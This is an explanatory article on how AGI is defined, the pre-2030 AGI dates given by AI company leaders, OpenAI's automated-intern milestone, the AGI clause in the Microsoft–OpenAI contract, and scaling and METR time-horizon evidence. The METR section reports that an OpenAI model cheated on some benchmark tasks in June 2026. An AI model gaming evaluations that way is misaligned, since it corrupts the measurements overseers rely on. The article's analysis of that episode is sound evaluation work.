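# Promises of artificial general intelligence before 2030 and the decisions they shape

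## What is AGI, and what does it mean to promise it by a date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Most definitions leave out physical skills such as plumbing. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. AGI was long a speculative goal, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study co-written by Legg, now calls it a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

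Several of those organisations give a year for AGI, in some cases before 2030. Readers can learn little from the year alone, because the threshold it refers to may be easy or hard to reach, and the year may come from a forecast, a plan, an advertisement or a contract.

### The main definitions

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave the best-known definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One can at least try to measure economic value, but the charter does not specify which work counts or how much of it is "most", and this has already caused disputes. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, basically met the definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and called for clearer milestones.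 The principles OpenAI published in 2026 give AGI less prominence than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, instead proposes a graded scale. It rates a system on generality (the range of tasks it can handle) and performance (how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill). "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" AGI the 90th and "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. A system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The ratings are based on what a system can do, even if nobody uses it for that work.

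Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at the Exceptional level, which means better than 99 professionals in 100. They place most older definitions, including Legg's, at the Competent level, which means as good as the median professional. On that reading, two companies that both promise "AGI by 2029" could be promising different levels. Genewein and colleagues use the Competent threshold, but add that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks, because current models are.

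In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, starting from tests that psychologists use on people. They divide cognition into ten abilities, among them reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Each is worth at most 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI. Because of the cap, excelling at one ability cannot make up for a weakness in another. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025 and since replaced by newer ones, scored 57 in total, with the full 10 points for mathematics and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. A critique, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), notes that the definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it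 performs well only when a person prompts it.

A similar scheme from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), scores ten faculties separately instead of giving a single total. Each score is the system's percentile relative to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Testing this will take time, because they find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

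Legg has also proposed a lower first threshold, "minimal AGI", which an artificial agent would meet if it could do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg would test for minimal AGI in two steps, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings then search for months for something ordinary it cannot do, and the system passes only if they find nothing.

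This distinction matters when comparing predicted dates. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which points to the early 2030s. Demis Hassabis, Legg's fellow co-founder, said in 2026 that AGI was two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, for which he proposed an "Einstein Test". This is much closer to Legg's full AGI, so Hassabis expects the harder milestone several years earlier than Legg does, although their headline dates are similar. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that both men help to direct, also uses a demanding definition, under which AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. At the platform's launch in September 2026, Legg said it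 was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

Surveys of AI researchers use two more terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in the wording of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Full automation of labor exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than workers. Respondents placed full automation more than sixty years later than HLMI, even though the two sound nearly equivalent, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), attribute the gap at least partly to framing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a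 study from the policy research organisation RAND, trace a weaker definition of HLMI to an earlier survey. It requires only that machines do "most human professions" as well as a typical person does.

### One system, several verdicts

An AI system could prove theorems that no mathematician can prove, and match the median professional on cognitive tasks that take up to a day, such as checking accounts or drafting a contract. The same system could do badly on a month-long office project, such as planning a company's move to a new building, because it does not retain in week four what it learned in week one.

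| Definition | Threshold | Verdict on the imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous; better than people at most economically valuable work | Fails: the median is not better than people, and long projects need supervision |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Passes, if most tasks on the list are short and learning within a day counts as learning |
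| Exceptional AGI (Morris and colleagues) | 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks | Fails, despite the mathematics |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points across ten abilities | Fails: 90 points at best, with none for memory storage |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Typical human tasks, with no weak point found in months of searching | Fails: testers find the weak point on the first long project |
| HLMI, strong version | Every task, better and more cheaply | Fails on a single counterexample |
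| Full automation of labor | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Fails: many occupations consist of long projects |

Everyone in this example agrees about what the system can do. The verdicts differ because a definition requiring "most" allows a weakness that one requiring "every" does not, and because the comparison may be with a typical adult, a skilled one or a top expert. If the system's performance on the short tasks rose to well above the median, the verdict under the charter would depend on whether one counts separate tasks, most of which are short, or whole jobs. An enthusiast could announce AGI on the same day that a sceptic denied it, both in good faith.

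A system can also fail every test in the table and still matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology may come before AGI, however it is defined.

### Forecasts, targets, sales claims and commitments

A forecast states how likely an event is by a given time. Legg's forecast gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. If no such system exists by then, the forecast is not refuted, because it gave that outcome an even chance. A single outcome can count against a probability only to some extent. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. A forecaster fails by scoring badly over many questions, for instance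 when events rated at 90% happen only half the time.

Some forecasts are conditional. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that "if the exponential continues", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* collects this and similar statements. If progress slows, the condition is not met and the forecast goes untested, but listeners who remember only the date will think it failed.

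A target is a date by which an organisation says it is trying to achieve something. The organisation misses the target if it hasn't succeeded by then, however likely anyone said success was. A company can sincerely adopt a target that it has a 20% chance of meeting, because a demanding date helps to organise the work. Announcing such a target is therefore poor evidence that the company thought success was likely, and missing it does little to show that the company was being deceitful.

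A sales claim is a statement made to win customers, investors or recruits. The speaker may also believe it, so a sales claim can also be a forecast. It fails if the product does not do what a reasonable buyer would understand the claim to promise, which is hard to show when the wording is vague. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, applies the term AGI to systems that work within a specific domain under close supervision. Every definition above would exclude these systems because they are not general enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". His statement gives no date, threshold or probability, and no later event could clearly falsify it.

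In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Altman had also said that AGI no longer seemed "like a moment in time". This is a reasonable view of a gradual process, and Morris and colleagues also prefer to treat AGI as a path rather than a single endpoint. But they propose separate tests for each level, so that a dated claim about a level can still turn out wrong. Without such tests, anyone who promises AGI by some year can always reply that it is arriving gradually.

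A contractual commitment obliges someone to do something, usually to pay, and it fails if they breach the contract. A company that signs for computing capacity through 2030 owes the money whether or not AGI arrives. A contract can also define AGI, as the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly did by equating it with $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. Public pledges are weaker than contracts but can also depend on a forecast. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter does not specify who would estimate that chance, and it leaves the details to later agreements.

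### How to read a forecast over years

A full forecast assigns probabilities to many years, but a headline reduces it to a single year. Suppose, for simplicity, that a forecaster considers only five arrival years possible.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| 2030 | 20% | 45% |
| 2033 | 20% | 65% |
| 2040 | 20% | 85% |
| 2070 | 15% | 100% |

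The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028. The median is 2033, the first year by which the total passes 50%. The mean weights each year by its probability:

0.25 × 2028 + 0.20 × 2030 + 0.20 × 2033 + 0.20 × 2040 + 0.15 × 2070 ≈ 2038

The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today, but unforeseen obstacles could delay it by decades, and those late years raise the mean. If the last 15% moved from 2070 to 2120, the mean would rise to about 2046, while the mode and median would not change. If the forecaster instead assigned that 15% to "never", there would be no finite mean, but the median would still be 2033.

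The same beliefs can therefore produce the headlines "AGI most likely in 2028" and "AGI expected in 2038". This forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but people use "by 2030" for both. Genewein and colleagues caution that when growth may be exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use for decisions. People need the 25% figure to plan for an early arrival and the 15% figure to plan for a long wait.

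### Capability, use and economic change

Even when forecasters define AGI and give a full probability distribution over dates, those dates can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. The capability will probably exist first inside the company that built it, where outsiders may not see it, and laboratory tests may not settle whether it exists.

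The delays between these events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own roll-out. But people may use only part of what a system can do. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* calls this gap a "capability overhang" and reports that a typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. OpenAI profits from heavier use, and computing power is only a rough proxy for useful work, but the figure suggests that adoption is uneven even among people who already have the product.

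According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast economic effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The survey terms refer to capability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces the instruction that respondents saw for HLMI: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Full automation of labor also refers to machines that people could build, but Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents read it that way, which may explain part of the sixty-year gap.

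Which event matters depends on the decision. Safety measures have to be ready when a dangerous capability first exists, which may be before any product launch. Labour and education policy can respond to economic effects as they appear. An investor who buys chips because they expect "AGI by 2030" needs paying customers before the chips wear out, and cannot work out when those customers will arrive from a forecast of the first capable system alone.

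## Which companies have set dates, and in what terms?

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said when they expect AGI or something close to it. They usually give a number of years from the time they speak, so the table below adds the implied calendar dates. Only OpenAI's two research milestones are targets, and the other entries are forecasts or statements too vague to test.

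| When | Who | Milestone | Timing | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | AI smarter than any single human | "Probably" by the end of 2025 | Forecast |
| Autumn 2024 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | "As soon as 10 years" (about 2034) | Forecast |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI", smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields | As early as 2026, possibly much later | Forecast of the earliest date |
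| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI, from the industry as a whole | Within Donald Trump's term (by January 2029) | Private assurance, reported by the press |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than people at almost everything | Two or three years (2027 to early 2028) | Forecast |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive capabilities | Three to five years (2028 to early 2030) | Forecast |
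| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence | "In sight", no year | Too vague to test |
| October 2025 | Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Target |
| October 2025 | Altman and Pachocki | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target |
| December 2025 | Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Forecast with a probability |
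| January 2026 | Amodei | AI better than people at essentially everything | A few years, "if the exponential continues" | Conditional forecast |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | Very likely within five years (by 2031) | Forecast |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | Three to five years (2029 to 2031) | Forecast |
| July 2026 | Altman | "The singularity" | Now | Too vague to test |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029) | Forecast |
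| November 2026 | Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | Forecast with a probability |

### How the dates have moved

Hassabis has changed his estimate the most. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying AGI could be "as soon as 10 years" away in autumn 2024 and "probably 3–5 years away" by January 2025. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), says he shortened his estimate from five years in April 2026 to two or three in October. Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer timelines from early 2026, so the exact sequence is disputed.

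Most of this change happened in the few months before January 2025. Hassabis's estimate that month of three to five years had its midpoint at the start of 2029. In June 2026 he repeated "three to five years", which by then meant 2029 to 2031. His October 2026 estimate of two to three years narrowed the range and brought the midpoint back to spring 2029. When he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", this was true of the time remaining, but the date was almost the same as in January 2025.

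澎湃新闻 attributes the October revision partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. Isomorphic reported in February 2026 that its main system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier biology model, on the hardest cases of a drug-like molecule binding to a protein. This is good evidence about one scientific task, but much weaker evidence that a single system will soon have every human cognitive ability, which is how Hassabis defines AGI.

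Legg's date has changed far less. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028, and in December 2025 he gave the same odds for minimal AGI, as The Decoder reported. On November 25, 2026 he raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This is the easiest forecast in the table to score because it combines a milestone, a probability and a deadline. If no such system exists at the end of 2027, Legg's 65% would get a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for his earlier 50%. Scoring may be delayed, though, because his test gives people months to search a system for weak points.

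Amodei's predictions have become less specific. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Three months later, in an interview quoted in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*, he was "relatively confident" that models would "gradually get better than us at almost everything" within two or three years, which puts the earliest date at January 2027. A year later he said only that it would take "a few years" if progress stayed exponential.

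Altman has named a date for AGI only indirectly. Axios cites a New York Times report that he told Trump, shortly before the January 2025 inauguration, that the industry would deliver AGI during the new administration. He said this privately to a politician whose support the industry wanted, and the public knows of it only second-hand. Altman's public statements are harder to test. In July 2026 he said, "We are, like, in the singularity now", referring to a hypothetical point after which AI advances too fast for people to foresee the results.

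Musk gave the earliest date, 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his prediction as missed. Zuckerberg gave no year, but his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* described superintelligence as "now in sight". Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2022 and a well-known critic of language models, has come to expect AGI within "several years", according to 80,000 Hours.

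Axios argued in early 2025 that "just a few years" is a convenient distance for a promise. It is soon enough to excite people, but most of them will have forgotten the promise by the time it falls due, so the speaker can make it again. If company leaders were doing this, their dates would slip by about a year every year. Hassabis's dates slipped at about that rate between January 2025 and June 2026, but not in October 2026, and Legg has kept to 2028 for 15 years. The slippage on shorter-range predictions was modest. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that what company leaders expected in six months mostly took six to 18.

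### Why some leaders stopped using the word AGI

As the dates drew closer, several leaders distanced themselves from the term "AGI". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects examples. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". Dario Amodei said he had "always disliked" it, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called it outdated. Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, described AGI as marketing "hypnosis".

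The promises that have replaced AGI are at least as ambitious. Zuckerberg writes of superintelligence and Altman of the singularity, while OpenAI has turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human work. The programmer Simon Willison said of this last term, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*). Some in the industry explain the change by saying that researchers now have loftier goals. Gizmodo argues instead that large language models cannot reach AGI and that the companies are backing away from a promise they cannot keep, but one would then expect the new promises to be more modest.

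A better explanation is that the term "AGI" had stopped being informative, because whether a system with uneven abilities qualifies depends on the definition. A leader who used the term had to defend a definition as well as a forecast. OpenAI may also have been cautious because the term had legal consequences under its contract with Microsoft.

Companies have not entirely dropped the term AGI. Constantin reported that Google DeepMind said AGI was close when it launched its institute in September 2026. Hassabis and Legg also give their dates for AGI. OpenAI still describes its mission as making AGI benefit everyone, but its dated targets are for something narrower.

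### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced two targets in a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these objectives the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme. When Pachocki gave the same dates, The Information described them as a very specific prediction. A prediction suggests that success is more likely than not, whereas someone could call a one-in-five chance plausible.

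On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The evidence came from OpenAI's own records of how its researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps.

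The most widely quoted figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as of mid-August. OpenAI divided its research agents' total running time into eight-hour days and compared that with its research staff's workdays. The ratio was below one until June. It measures how long the agents ran, whether or not they achieved anything. One agent running around the clock logs three agent-workdays for each day its user works. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, however, described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, correctly called it runtime, and Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned readers about how the number may sound.

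Other figures show that the agents had become part of daily work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, went from modest use in January to more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one support team stopped holding office hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown, so the agents do not account for all of the increase.

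Success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. The analysis excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, which would inflate the rates if failures are harder to recognise than successes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The definition includes longer tasks, of up to a few days, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

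Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The objection is fair, but OpenAI did not invent the definition after the fact. Six months before the deadline, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. However, Heaven called the intern "autonomous", while in the September definition it works "under human direction". OpenAI also published results that weaken its case, such as the intervention figure and the finding that agents did very little high-level planning.

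The larger problem is that the definition does not say how well a system must perform to qualify. Suppose one system completes 30% of three-day tasks and needs several corrections on each, while another completes 90% with no help. Both can carry out such tasks under human direction, so OpenAI could call either one an intern. To make the claim testable, OpenAI would have had to specify the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted help in advance, and let outsiders run the test. Its data support the claim that agents do a large amount of useful research work with supervision, but do not show how reliably the agents complete tasks that last several days.

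Narrow milestones are still easier to test than AGI, especially when an outside party sets the test. AI Forecast Ledger tracks a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42 that year, which met the competition's gold standard and settled the question. The site also tracks Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which it grades as missed. That milestone is just as narrow, but the verdict depends on whose code is counted. OpenAI's intern milestone falls between these cases because it has a clear deadline but a loose threshold.

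The March 2028 target is defined even more loosely. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, under human supervision. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A system could meet OpenAI's description without choosing its own questions. Heaven reports a plan for many agents to work together, which Pachocki likened to "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI could also miss the date for reasons other than capability. It says it will slow or stop development if safety requires it, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026.

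Even fully reaching this milestone would not settle whether OpenAI had built AGI. A system that excels at AI research might be unable to run a shop or negotiate a contract, and would then fail most definitions of AGI. OpenAI chose this milestone because it could speed up progress towards everything else.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

For almost seven years, a declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI could have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". The rights would lapse at AGI so that such a powerful technology would serve OpenAI's mission instead of one investor.

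Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, so it was just as vague. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft, which had by then invested more than $13 billion in the company, worried it would do so prematurely. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a legal dispute as almost inevitable, because so much money depended on an event that nobody could identify with certainty.

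A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. The Information saw documents saying that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test protected Microsoft against an early declaration, but it had little to do with intelligence, since a narrow product with enough customers could pass it. It also left room for argument, because it required only "the ability to generate" the profits, which someone could claim before the money arrived. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he did not expect anyone to achieve AGI as the contract defined it any time soon.

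In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the same terms: if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify it. They also reduced what depended on the verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would still have had three main effects:

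- Microsoft would lose the exclusivity of its licence, and its Azure cloud service would no longer be the only one to offer developers direct access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, apart from payments it already owed.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030.

OpenAI therefore still stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late, but neither could settle the matter alone. The announcements did not include the panel members' names or the test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed.

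Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again. Under the terms they announced on April 27 (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider.

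The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. Willison more cautiously inferred the same from the phrase about technology progress, because neither announcement mentions AGI. The inference is sound for the revenue share, since OpenAI's payments now end on a fixed date whether or not anyone thinks it has built AGI. A finding of AGI also can't end Microsoft's exclusivity, because Microsoft no longer has any. The two companies have therefore replaced a disputed milestone with fixed dates in the terms that involve the most money. Neither announcement covers the confidential research methods, so it is unclear whether a finding of AGI could still end Microsoft's rights to those before 2030.

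## What is the evidence that AGI could arrive before 2030?

Company leaders base their dates largely on trends that outsiders can partly check. Benjamin Todd wrote the fullest public version of the argument for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He thinks the company leaders are too optimistic, but that putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% would be clearly overconfident. His argument starts from four methods that have made AI better and seem likely to keep working until at least 2028.

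### What drives the improvement

The first method is pretraining. Developers have a neural network predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of examples, and adjust the network to reduce its errors. More computing power allows a larger network and more data, and performance has risen steadily with each tenfold increase. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, while algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. Together, these raise "effective compute" twelvefold a year. At that rate, a model trained in 2028 could use 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-4 did in 2023. The same increase separates GPT-4 from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. Amodei has put the cost of such a training run at about $10 billion, which several companies can afford.

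After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning. They give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics puzzles. The model writes out its reasoning, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. This started to work well in 2024. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with PhDs in the field. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning to a later model, GPT-4o, to produce o1, which scored 70%, about as well as the PhDs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o1's successor, o3. The two predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o's overall capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Developers can also use correct solutions to train the next model, so they depend less on the limited supply of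 human writing.

Models that reason reliably can make use of more thinking time. OpenAI had o1 think for up to 100 times longer than normal, and its accuracy on coding problems kept rising.

Finally, agent software runs the model in a loop. The model makes a plan, uses a tool such as a code editor, stores the result in memory and revises the plan until it reaches the goal. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. This may be why coding agents disappointed many people in 2025 but seemed extremely useful to many engineers by early 2026. In finance, Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's work was "all garbage" after the first few sentences. In May, he said that agents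 were doing in hours or days what had taken staff with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months.

Researchers have also found a new method every year or two, often just as an older one seemed to be reaching its limits, but that is a short record to extrapolate from. In 2024, reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. It now uses more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. The gains have also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, which is a setting recent training has not focused on.

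### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely cited measure of progress. Its time horizon expresses what an AI agent can do as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert estimate where METR has no reliable times.
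2. The AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the task's length, t: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)). The constants a and b differ between agents.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

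A three-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The comparison is with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who already knows the code would need less time.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds and GPT-4's was a few minutes. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its figures unreliable. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) first reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) calculated a slightly shorter doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every four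 months.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 and 2025, the leading models crossed the easier stretch, which may account for some of the recent speed of progress.

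Long time horizons are also getting harder to measure. METR acknowledged that only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite had measured human completion times. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these numbers. In November, it introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

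### Extrapolating the time horizon

In September 2026, the best models could do three-hour tasks with 80% success. Task length would have to double about 5.8 times to reach a work-month of 167 hours (log₂(167 / 3) ≈ 5.8). That would take about 23 months if it doubles every four months, and 41 if it doubles every seven. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take 9.4 doublings, or about 38 months at the faster rate and 66 at the slower one.

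The starting date is open to question, because Todd reports that models had already reached three hours in April. The table gives both versions.

| Three hours reached in | Horizon doubles every | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 4 months | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| April 2026 | 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |
| September 2026 | 4 months | August 2028 | November 2029 |
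| September 2026 | 7 months | February 2030 | March 2032 |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting point. Even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by only 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. Todd expected a horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track. That would be one doubling in the eight months from April, closer to the older, slower trend. One doubling is too little to establish a rate, but it is a reason not to treat a four-month doubling time as settled.

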